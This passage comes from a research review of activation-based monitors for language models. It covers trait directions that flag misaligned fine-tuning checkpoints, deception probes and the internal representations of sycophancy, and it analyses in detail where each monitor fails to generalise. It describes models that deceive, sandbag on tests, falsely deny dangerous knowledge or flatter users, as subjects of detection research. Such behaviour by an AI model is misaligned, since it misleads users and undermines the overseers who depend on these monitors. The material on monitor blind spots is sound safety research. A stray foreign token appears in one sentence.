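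The actual directions overlap about as much as in the example, with the average absolute cosine ranging from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma. Honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative ones with the other three traits. Reversing the directions of those three traits makes most of the cosines positive without changing the component's share. The formula then gives a share of roughly 35% for Qwen and 50% for Gemma. A small sample raises the share further, because one or two long drifts can dominate the sample.

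Statisticians often use parallel analysis to decide whether a component is larger than chance would produce. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes, the method simulates data with the same variances but no correlations and keeps the first component only if it exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the simulated first components. This would be the wrong null for the seven readings, because random drift produces correlated readings when the trait directions overlap, and so could pass the test.

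Nghiem and colleagues used three tests to deal with the overlap. In the first, they applied PCA to the native activations before taking any trait readings, so the trait directions could not affect the result. The second was Gram-whitening, which multiplies the readings by G^(−1/2). In the example with cosines of 0.3, this divides the part shared by all seven readings by √2.8 and everything else by √0.7, so that random drift has the same variance in every direction.

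For the third test, they replaced each run's drift with a random direction of the same length, took its seven trait readings, and recorded the first component's share of the variance. They repeated this 1,000 times. This isotropic null keeps the lengths of the drifts and the overlap between the trait directions, but removes any direction the drifts have in common. They made a similar null for the native activations. All figures in the table are percentages of variance.

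| Model | Trait readings | Trait readings, whitened | Isotropic null, 95th percentile | Native activations | Native null, 95th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama | 84.6 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 50.2 | 12.8 |
| Mistral | 94.4 | 90.3 | 66.5 | 36.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen | 91.9 | 89.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemma | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 24.2 |
| All four | 78.6 | 56.9 | 54.5 | – | – |

The first component exceeded its null in every model, so overlap between the directions cannot explain all of it. Overlap does explain a good part of the pooled figure, which whitening reduced from 78.6% to 56.9%. The whitened figure is not comparable with the null's 54.5%, because that null still includes the overlap that whitening removes, and a null for whitened readings would be lower.

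Another reason the nulls are probably too easy to beat is that they draw a new direction for every run, even though each model's 12 runs are four datasets repeated with three seeds. Runs that differ only in seed should drift in much the same direction. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the drifts from different seeds had cosines of at least 0.973. If four datasets moved a model equally far in four unrelated directions, and all three seeds gave identical results, the first component would explain 33% of the variance in the native activations. Mistral's 36.9% is barely higher. The other three models are well above 33%, though unequal drift lengths could account for some of the difference. A stricter null would draw one random direction per dataset and use it for all three seeds.

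### Detecting dangerous checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues then used both kinds of reading to predict the rate of misaligned answers. For each model, they fitted a regressor to 156 calibration checkpoints and raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. The trait monitor used all seven readings, and the axis monitor used only the size of the reading on the first component.

The experiment used three regressors to predict the rate from the readings. Ridge regression, a linear method, uses a weighted sum of the readings and penalizes large weights. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which splits the checkpoints by questions such as whether the honesty reading has fallen by more than a certain amount. Gradient boosting also uses trees, but fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

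| Readings | Regressor | Missed, of 217 dangerous | Flagged, of 251 safe | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 4 (1.8%) | 5 (2.0%) | 0.989 |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 5 (2.3%) | 29 (11.6%) | 0.983 |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 36 (16.6%) | 53 (21.1%) | 0.936 |
| First component | Random forest | 41 (18.9%) | 12 (4.8%) | 0.939 |
| First component | Gradient boosting | 43 (19.8%) | 8 (3.2%) | 0.902 |
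| First component | Ridge | 42 (19.4%) | 53 (21.1%) | 0.913 |

With a random forest, the axis missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven traits. With ridge regression, the axis missed 42 and the traits missed 36, and both falsely flagged 53 safe ones. That difference of six is small, especially as checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Nearly all of the reduction in misses from using seven traits therefore requires a nonlinear regressor. A nonlinear regressor is not enough on its own, because switching the axis to a random forest removed most of its false alarms but reduced its misses only from 42 to 41.

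A forest can use combinations of traits that a weighted sum cannot. It could learn that a large drop in harmlessness is dangerous only if honesty also drops. A simpler explanation is that the linear monitor may rank checkpoints well but put the 6% line in the wrong place. A later test on a fourth dataset, described below, suggests this. Ridge regression on the seven readings had an AUROC of at least 0.993 within every model there, yet it flagged all 45 safe Mistral checkpoints and missed all eight dangerous Qwen ones. In that test, a better threshold for each model would have removed most of the errors without any nonlinear combination of traits. It would be informative to compare the forest with a curve fitted to a weighted sum of the seven readings, which would allow a nonlinear response but not the combinations a forest can use.

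The errors are also concentrated in one model, Llama, which accounted for 35 of the 41 dangerous checkpoints that the axis missed with a random forest. Across the other three models, the axis missed six dangerous checkpoints and raised ten false alarms, while the trait monitor missed four and raised two.

Two Llama runs with almost the same axis reading may explain this. The run trained on insecure code was 4.0% misaligned, and the run trained on the subtly wrong advice was 29.2% misaligned. The insecure code was in the calibration data and the advice was held out, so the axis monitor had learned from the first run that a reading of about 0.49 in Llama was safe. The seven trait readings had different profiles in the two runs, so the trait monitor could tell them apart.

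The axis was also at a disadvantage because Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to all four models together, while the trait readings came from directions fitted to each model separately. Each model's own first component had a cosine of between 0.81 and 0.96 with the pooled one.

The honesty reading alone did better than the first component. Nghiem and colleagues dropped traits one at a time, using only calibration data to choose which, and honesty was the last one left. A random forest using only the honesty reading missed 6 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (2.76%). They do not report its false alarm rate, so it may not match the full set. Still, the first component's poor result is not evidence that one reading is too few, because the first component follows the largest movements during training, including harmless ones, and isn't built to separate dangerous checkpoints from safe ones.

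The seven traits had a large advantage on the held-out advice datasets, but not in a comparison that tested how well the monitors generalised between the calibration datasets. Nghiem and colleagues left out each calibration dataset in turn and trained classifiers to predict directly whether a checkpoint was dangerous. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous checkpoints caught and the share of safe ones passed. Logistic regression, a linear method, scored 82.3% with the first component and 76.9% with the seven traits. Random forests scored 74.4% and 74.7%, respectively.

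### Other directions and other summaries

To find out whether the labels matter, Nghiem and colleagues repeated the test with seven directions for traits that have little to do with safety: verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. With a random forest, these directions missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% for the alignment-related traits and 43.9% on average for seven random directions. The choice of directions therefore matters, at least with a nonlinear regressor.

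They also tried several readings that don't use the seven traits. For each one, the table gives the result with the fewest missed cases, except for the persona direction, where they used the calibration data to choose the regressor.

| Readings | Regressor | Missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Evil" persona direction | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole activation drift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
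| Seven principal components of the activations | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Seven components fitted to misalignment rates | Ridge | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder features | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona direction missed only eight dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 safe ones. With a random forest, it missed 32 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21 safe ones. It was therefore useful as a single measure but did not perform as well as the seven traits.

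Nghiem and colleagues computed the seven principal components from each model's activation drift across the calibration runs. They adapted the method from Soligo and colleagues, who had used one direction to suppress misalignment and had not built a monitor. With ridge regression, the components classified 90.6% of held-out checkpoints correctly, compared with 81.0% for the seven labelled traits. With a random forest, the components did far worse than the traits and missed 58.5% of dangerous checkpoints, which Nghiem and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The traits cannot overfit the calibration runs because Nghiem and colleagues fixed them before any fine-tuning, an advantage that doesn't depend on what the traits mean.

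Counting missed cases at a fixed threshold exaggerates some of these differences. With gradient boosting, the sparse-autoencoder features missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints because the predicted rates were too low to trigger alarms. They still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.975, close to the best trait monitor's 0.989. The autoencoder was also small and trained in a few seconds on a limited sample of activations, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger ones used elsewhere.

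### Drift without misalignment

Harmless fine-tuning also shifts trait readings, as Kaplan found. Nghiem and colleagues tested whether their monitor would raise false alarms after such training. They used a fourth held-out dataset, in which the assistant endorses reckless behaviour in extreme sports, and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then trained each model on either the reckless or the careful answers, in 24 runs with 312 checkpoints.

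The final misalignment rates were between 7.4% and 26.4% after fine-tuning on reckless answers and below 0.5% after fine-tuning on careful ones. But the careful answers also caused considerable drift. In Llama, this drift was 72% as long as the drift from reckless answers, and longer than the drift from reckless answers in any other model. A single limit on drift length for all models would therefore not separate the harmless runs from the dangerous ones.

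The seven-trait random forest missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. All six missed checkpoints had actual misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, where one or two answers determine whether a checkpoint is labeled dangerous. Four of the six were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. In Llama, the forest's predicted misalignment rate after careful answers was 21% of its prediction after reckless ones. The drift itself was reduced much less.

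This is good evidence that the monitor responds to the content of the training answers, not just the amount of training. It is weaker evidence for using seven readings instead of one. At the end of training, the reckless runs had drifted further than the careful ones in every model, so a separate limit on drift length for each model could also have told them apart. Nghiem and colleagues report no results for the axis monitor on this dataset. The two sets of answers may also differ in style, since GPT-4o wrote only the careful ones.

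### What the individual traits contribute

Three traits can be enough for detection.使用 honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together produced the same number of errors as using all seven traits: four missed cases and five false alarms. Other sets of three can do much worse. When sets were ranked on the calibration data by their result on the model where they did worst, harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking came first. On the held-out data, however, that set missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama.

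Which traits matter also varies by model. Nghiem and colleagues ranked the traits in each model by how much removing each one lowered the AUROC. They left Gemma out of the comparison because its score stayed near the maximum whichever trait they removed. The median rank correlation between the other three models was 0.04, and no trait was in the best three-trait set for all three models.

A low-ranked trait may still be a good detector, because the traits overlap. Honesty ranked sixth of seven in both Llama and Qwen, although the honesty reading alone caught nearly all dangerous checkpoints. Removing a trait makes little difference if the remaining readings carry the same information, so a low rank means that the other traits can replace it.

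Nghiem and colleagues accordingly describe the seven traits as a joint coordinate system and do not treat them as disentangled probes of separate behaviours. An alarm based on the honesty reading is thus no evidence that the model has become dishonest in particular, since the reading may have changed because of a broader shift with a component along the honesty direction.

The experiment could hardly have shown more than this, because the monitors had to predict a single number, the overall rate of misaligned answers. That number leaves out much of what a trait profile should describe. Domingues and colleagues found that the rate on the eight standard questions explained 79% of the variance in hostility towards humans across 104 fine-tuned models, but only 43% of the variance in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics gave an average rate of 0.00 on those questions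 but raised deception by 0.31 on a scale where 1 is the worst attainable score. Fine-tuning on insecure code also gave a rate of 0.00 but raised discrimination by 0.18.

The Llama run with insecure code counts as safe because only 4.0% of its answers were misaligned, so by that standard its large axis reading looks like an error. The reading might also reflect changes that the questions did not measure. Testing whether seven readings identify the kind of misalignment would require separate behavioural scores for each trait. Nghiem and colleagues had another model score responses to 140 prompts on the seven traits, but they compared the monitor only with the average score. The monitor explained 83% of the variance in how far that average had fallen.

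### Where the monitors fail

Even the best monitor gave little advance warning. In 16 of the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, it first raised an alarm at the same checkpoint where the misalignment rate crossed 6%. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four. The monitor's practical use is to avoid generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor also needs enough dangerous training examples. Nghiem and colleagues refitted the monitors without any of the three advice datasets but with the extreme sports data, then tested them on advice. The monitors missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When the extreme sports data was removed too, they missed 68.0%. Qwen and Gemma then had no dangerous calibration checkpoints and Llama had three, and the monitors for these three models missed every dangerous case. This happened because a random forest predicts an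 average of rates in its training data, so it can't predict a rate above 6% if none of those rates is above 6%. Mistral still had 65 dangerous examples from other datasets, and its monitor missed only 1.9%.

The right threshold depended on the training method. When the trait monitor calibrated on LoRA runs was applied to full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, though it raised no false alarms and its AUROC was still 0.931. Drift builds up over about 60 steps under LoRA but levels off within 10 under full fine-tuning, so the same amount of drift does not correspond to the same misalignment rate. The axis monitor missed 34.8% of dangerous checkpoints with a random forest and 48.4% with ridge regression.

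Nghiem and colleagues then chose the threshold that would have worked best on these runs, allowing at most 5% false alarms. With ridge regression, the monitor using seven traits missed 8.1% and the one using the axis missed 9.7%. With random forests, they missed 8.9% and 23.3%. A developer would need labelled runs of the new kind to choose this threshold. But the result again shows little difference between using the seven traits and the single axis in a linear monitor, once both have a suitable threshold.

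The nonlinear monitors were the least reliable on a new model. Nghiem and colleagues fitted the monitors to the four smaller models together and applied them to Qwen 2.5 14B without recalibration. The random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, gradient boosting missed 52 and ridge regression missed 19. On Phi-4, also a 14-billion-parameter model, all three caught every dangerous checkpoint and flagged between 7% and 15% of the safe ones. The smaller models' results did not indicate in advance which of the two larger models the monitors would work on. Calibrating the random forest on Qwen 14B's own runs reduced its misses to nine, with no false alarms.

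In long harmless runs, the axis did better than the seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and on risky financial advice. The drift from harmless training kept growing, and a monitor that used only the axis reading wrongly flagged about 69% of the Alpaca checkpoints. A monitor that also used the number of training steps, and the axis reading divided by that number, flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints in three models and 2.8% in Gemma, and it caught every dangerous checkpoint in the financial runs. All monitors in this comparison had an additional long harmless run in their calibration data.

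Using the seven trait readings with the step count did worse. Logistic regression on these inputs flagged 95% of harmless checkpoints in Llama, 47% in Qwen and 33% in Gemma. A random forest flagged almost none in Llama and Qwen but 49% in Gemma. With seven readings, a regressor has more ways to fit patterns peculiar to short runs, which may not hold in longer ones.

The most serious failure came when training started from a model that was already misaligned. The monitor measures drift from the starting point, so it doesn't detect misalignment that was already there. When calibrated on clean models, it never raised an alarm in these runs. Recalibrating it did not restore a usable alarm at the 6% threshold, and at thresholds up to 15% it caught every dangerous checkpoint but also flagged every safe one. The two error rates were moderate only when Nghiem and colleagues raised both the alarm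 threshold and the cutoff for calling a checkpoint dangerous to a misalignment rate of about 22%. The monitor then missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. A developer who uses such a monitor therefore has to check the starting model's behaviour by some other means.

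## Deception and sycophancy: one probe or one for each kind

Nghiem and colleagues used one direction for honesty, so their measure doesn't distinguish between a bluff, a cover-up and a white lie. If a model represents these behaviours differently, one probe may miss some of them, and a developer would do better with a probe for each kind. Researchers have tested this most directly for deception and sycophancy.

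### Training a probe on a pair of instructions

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe starts from two system prompts. The generic pair tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. After each prompt, the researchers inserted the same factual statement, such as a sentence about the blue whale, as the model's reply. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the prompt from the activations at the reply tokens, leaving out the last five so that the probe could not rely on how the statement ended.

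In this training data, the model does not deceive anyone without being instructed to, so the probe, like some trait directions, may encode the instruction more than the behaviour.

For the specific probes, Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds of deception from a published taxonomy and had a language model write a prompt pair for each. The kinds include white lies, evasion, concealment, forgery and overt lies. In the pair for bluffing, for example, the honest prompt instructs the model to express its uncertainty, and the dishonest one instructs it to sound certain when it isn't. Seven control pairs cover non-deceptive behaviours, such as joking and role-play. Another 34 pairs reword the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

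Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt pair, factual statements, reply tokens and layer. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. They conclude that the probes respond more to deceptive intent than to the subject of the statement.

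These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The prompts differed a great deal, but the Gemma probes used only three layers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared layers further apart in another open model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. On one dataset, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 a fifth of the way through the model and 0.31 two-thirds of the way through. So the choice of layer can still matter to a developer, despite its 2.7% share.

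### Choosing a probe for each dataset

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies, in situations that included role-play, pressure to lie and deliberate underperformance on tests. The generic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation sample, reached 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The table gives five of the ten datasets. MASK is a benchmark that gives a model a reason to lie and separately checks what it believes.

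| Dataset | Generic probe | Best type-specific probe | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |

The known-facts dataset alone accounts for 30% of the average gain. The generic probe did worse than chance on it, so reversing the probe's sign would have raised its AUROC from 0.374 to 0.626. Without this dataset, the average gain falls from 0.108 to 0.084.

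The 0.797 figure is a ceiling because the researchers chose each winning probe after seeing its score on the test data. Suppose 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.035, which is typical for about 200 replies. The best score would average about 0.76, even though all 16 probes are equally good. The real probes scored the same replies, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller, but it probably still accounts for some of the gain. Someone deploying a monitor also has no labelled test set for choosing a probe, and may not know which kind of deception to expect.

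The figure for the best single probe, by contrast, may be too low, because a more representative validation sample might have led to a better probe. The sample came from only three of the ten datasets, and these included neither MASK nor deliberate underperformance, where the generic probe was weakest. The gap of 0.076 between the best single probe and the best probe for each dataset therefore probably overstates the advantage of having many probes.

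Natarajan and colleagues tested whether the choice of probe was more than luck. They split each dataset in half, chose the best type-specific probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other, repeating this with ten random splits. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and was in the top three 67% of the time, compared with about 19%. Most of the choices therefore reflect real differences between probes. But on the doubling-down dataset, the probe rankings on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so the gain of 0.162 there is less trustworthy. The check also doesn't test how the chosen probes perform in new situations, because both halves come from the same dataset.

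For a test closer to deployment, they generated new data for each of the 16 kinds, telling the model either to engage in that kind of deception or not to. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but in the other 8 cases at least three probes did better than the matching one. Some matching probes had almost perfect scores, such as 0.999 for evasion and 0.989 for forgery, but many other probes also did well on those two datasets.

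### A truthful answer flagged as deceptive

The generic probe's label can be misleading. In one example, a system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and highlight the company's commitment to safety, even if this means omitting or downplaying information. An airline executive then asks, yes or no, whether Boeing knew about problems with the 737 MAX's flight-control software before the crashes but did not address them promptly. The model answers truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe for overt lies correctly treats it as honest.

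Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie, whereas the overt-lie probe depends more on whether the answer is correct. A later experiment in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. They asked Llama 3.3 70B simple questions, such as what 7 + 6 is, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in the wrong format, (13), with a wrong answer in the right format, [11]. A probe trained on nearly the same generic pair had an AUROC of 0.170 for ranking correct answers as more honest, which means it ranked the wrong but correctly formatted answer as more honest 83% of the time.

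The training data may teach the probe to do this. In the original recipe, all the statements are true, so they obey the instruction to be honest and disobey the instruction to be dishonest. A probe can separate the two groups by detecting disobedience, at least where the remaining tokens reveal it. The truthful spokesperson disobeys in the same way.

To test more realistic falsehoods, von Klinski and colleagues had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In one version, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed just by detecting the character. In a stricter version, both answers follow the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for three probes in Llama.

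| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True statements after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues built the last probe themselves. They added training examples in which a system prompt demands the wrong answer, and labelled each reply by whether it was true, so the probe could no longer use obedience as a proxy for honesty. Its perfect score on the bracket test was expected, because they designed the training data to separate the two. Its result on the character test is more impressive, because the training data contained no characters. Across three models, the probe scored at least 0.900 on both versions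 of that test.

A generic probe's failures therefore don't prove that deception needs many probes, because better training data may fix some of those failures. However, von Klinski and colleagues tested only false statements. A model can conceal something without saying anything false, and their results don't show whether the same probe would detect that. Obedience also doesn't fully explain the failures, since the second probe in the table did well under the same character prompt despite doing very badly on the bracket test.

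### Sixteen names, fewer mechanisms

Natarajan and colleagues also grouped the probes whose scores tended to agree across all the test replies. The probes for the 16 kinds formed four groups, and the seven controls formed a fifth.

| Kinds of deception | Average correlation within the group |
|---|---:|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.85 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, dishonesty under pressure | 0.53 |
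| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.59 |
| Counterfeit | – |

Six of the sixteen probes form the largest correlated group and give nearly the same scores, so an alarm from all six is little more evidence than an alarm from one. The sixteen probes therefore need not detect sixteen different mechanisms. The grouping also doesn't follow the meanings of the probes' names very closely. The counterfeiting prompt tells the model to make up sources or evidence, and the forgery prompt tells it to fabricate details or evidence. These instructions are almost the same, but the forgery probe agrees with the white-lie probe, while the counterfeiting probe belongs to no group. The honest prompts paired with these two differ more, which suggests that incidental wording may have made counterfeiting look like a separate kind of deception.

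The correlations could also overstate how similar the probes are. They pool replies from ten datasets, and two probes that both score one dataset higher than another will correlate even if they rank the replies within each dataset differently. Overlap between the probes' directions also raises the correlations.

The type-specific probes learn from instructed deception, but a monitor is meant to catch a model that deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two settings in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Luikham trained classifiers to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, and the table gives the percentage of each that the classifiers identified correctly.

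| Training data | Test data | Fabrication | Omission | Honest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100 | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4 | 39.3 | 99.5 |

A classifier trained on instructed deception misclassified most spontaneous deception as honest. A simpler probe that only separated deceptive replies from honest ones transferred better, with an average accuracy of 89.3% over the two classes when Luikham trained it on the last token of the prompt. Probes that distinguish kinds of deception may therefore transfer less well to real cases than probes that only detect deception. Natarajan and colleagues' synthetic test used instructed deception, so it probably overstates how well type-specific probes would work in deployment.

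Moustafa and colleagues found that matching the training data to a kind of lie gave no consistent advantage. They trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture of the three, and tested them on four sets of model-generated lies. No training set was best for every test set, and the best one for a given test set sometimes changed with the layer. The mixture was never the best. They report no significance tests, so small differences may be noise, but some failures were too large to be chance. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the linear probe trained on the supplemented data consistently ranked the denials as more honest than the truthful replies, with an AUROC of only 0.13 or 0.14, depending on the layer.

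The activations contained the information needed for detection. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of the ten test datasets, and nine of these probes scored at least 0.993 on the rest of their dataset. The hard part is finding a direction that works on data it was not trained on. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes one way to do this with a single probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that used only a few principal components of the activations did almost as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Someone still has to choose the components, but interpreting them helped identify some of the useful ones.

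### Agreement and praise

In work on sycophancy, researchers have also tried to change each behaviour separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim although it can give the right answer. In genuine agreement, the model agrees with a true claim. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whether or not it agrees with them.

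Their examples were arithmetic problems and simple facts. For instance, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. To rule out wrong answers caused by ignorance, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when nobody suggested an answer. They then computed a difference of means for each behaviour, using the model's activations at the end of the reply.

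In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99. A monitor that read an early layer would therefore detect agreement without distinguishing between the two kinds. By layer 25, the cosine between them had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout the model.

Steering was the stronger test. The table shows the change in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points averaged over layers.

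| Model | Steering direction | Targeted behaviour | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
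| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In every row, the targeted behaviour changed at least three times as much as the others. Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the directions of the other two behaviours. This is good evidence that reducing flattery does not necessarily reduce false agreement, and that a single sycophancy score can fail to show which of them has changed.

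It is weaker evidence that the model has a special mechanism for sycophantic agreement. Suppose it represents only two things, whether the reply agrees with the user and whether the reply is true. With 1 for yes and −1 for no, sycophantic agreement is (1, −1) and genuine agreement is (1, 1). A reply that disagrees with the user is (−1, 1) if it is true and (−1, −1) if it is false. With equal numbers of all four, subtracting the mean of the other three from each kind of agreement gives:

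sycophantic: (1, −1) − (−1/3, 1/3) = (4/3, −4/3)

genuine: (1, 1) − (−1/3, −1/3) = (4/3, 4/3)

These directions have a cosine of 0. If the early layers do not yet represent truth, the second entry disappears and the cosine is 1. The two-feature account therefore predicts roughly the change from 0.99 to 0.07 that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. It could also explain the selective steering, because pushing towards agreement and falsehood makes the model repeat a false claim, but the two pushes oppose each other when the claim is true. Steering with separate directions for agreement and truth would show whether these two features are enough to explain the results.

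The effects were much smaller on less artificial questions. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Steering strongly towards sycophantic agreement raised this by 2.9 points and changed genuine agreement by 0.1. In conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief, the same kind of steering made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on a five-turn scale, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions raised the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither test included natural examples of praise, so the evidence for separating praise comes mainly from the artificial data.

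### Facts, opinions and motives

Sycophantic agreement may also divide into kinds. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In their conversations, the user objects after the assistant either corrects a false claim or stays neutral on the user's opinion. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of the assistant's next reply. The table gives the probes' AUROCs.

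| Model | Tested on | Trained on facts | Trained on opinions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In Gemma, the steering vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine 0.84), and each worked about as well on the other kind as on its own. In Llama, the two vectors pointed in different directions (cosine −0.11), and each worked better on its own kind. Factual sycophancy changed by 22 percentage points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector. Opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual vector.

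Yet a single probe trained on both kinds did as well as the separate probes, even in Llama. Like a summary axis, a direction between the two kinds picks up a shift in either at a reduced size, which is enough if the shift is large compared with the noise. A developer needs separate probes to tell which kind has occurred, or to catch shifts too weak for the shared probe. The probe trained on a mixture in Moustafa and colleagues' experiment did worse, probably because they tested it on lies unlike its training data, whereas Baez and colleagues tested on more examples of the same two kinds.

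Knowing which kind of sycophancy has occurred can help in correcting it. With one combined steering vector, Baez and colleagues lowered Llama's sycophancy to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before its replies deteriorated too much. With two vectors whose strengths were set separately, they lowered it to 9% and 7%. Some of this improvement comes from having more settings to try.

Other proposals divide sycophancy by motive. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B system prompts for three characters, one who agrees out of warmth, one who agrees to win approval and one who agrees to avoid conflict. Across 948 situations, a linear probe identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a judge that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time. Each character had its own system prompt, so the probe could score perfectly by recognising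 the prompt. Accuracy was still 96.7% without the prompts, when the situation alone was supposed to produce the motive. But the situations for different motives also differ in their text, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting those differences.

Before building a sycophancy probe, researchers have to decide which replies count as sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose counting a reply as sycophantic only if it moves towards something the user believes or wants and becomes less accurate, critical or independent as a result. Their definition excludes warmth and genuine agreement but includes misleading praise and silence about a false premise. They tried it on 48 examples with human annotators but did not test whether models represent these distinctions.

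### When a split is well supported

There is a good case for splitting a label if steering along each direction changes the matching behaviour much more than the other, and each probe predicts its own kind best on new data. High accuracy at sorting the original examples is not enough. Jain and colleagues achieved it without showing that they could steer the model from one motive to another, and their three motives shared a dominant direction and most of the same attention heads.

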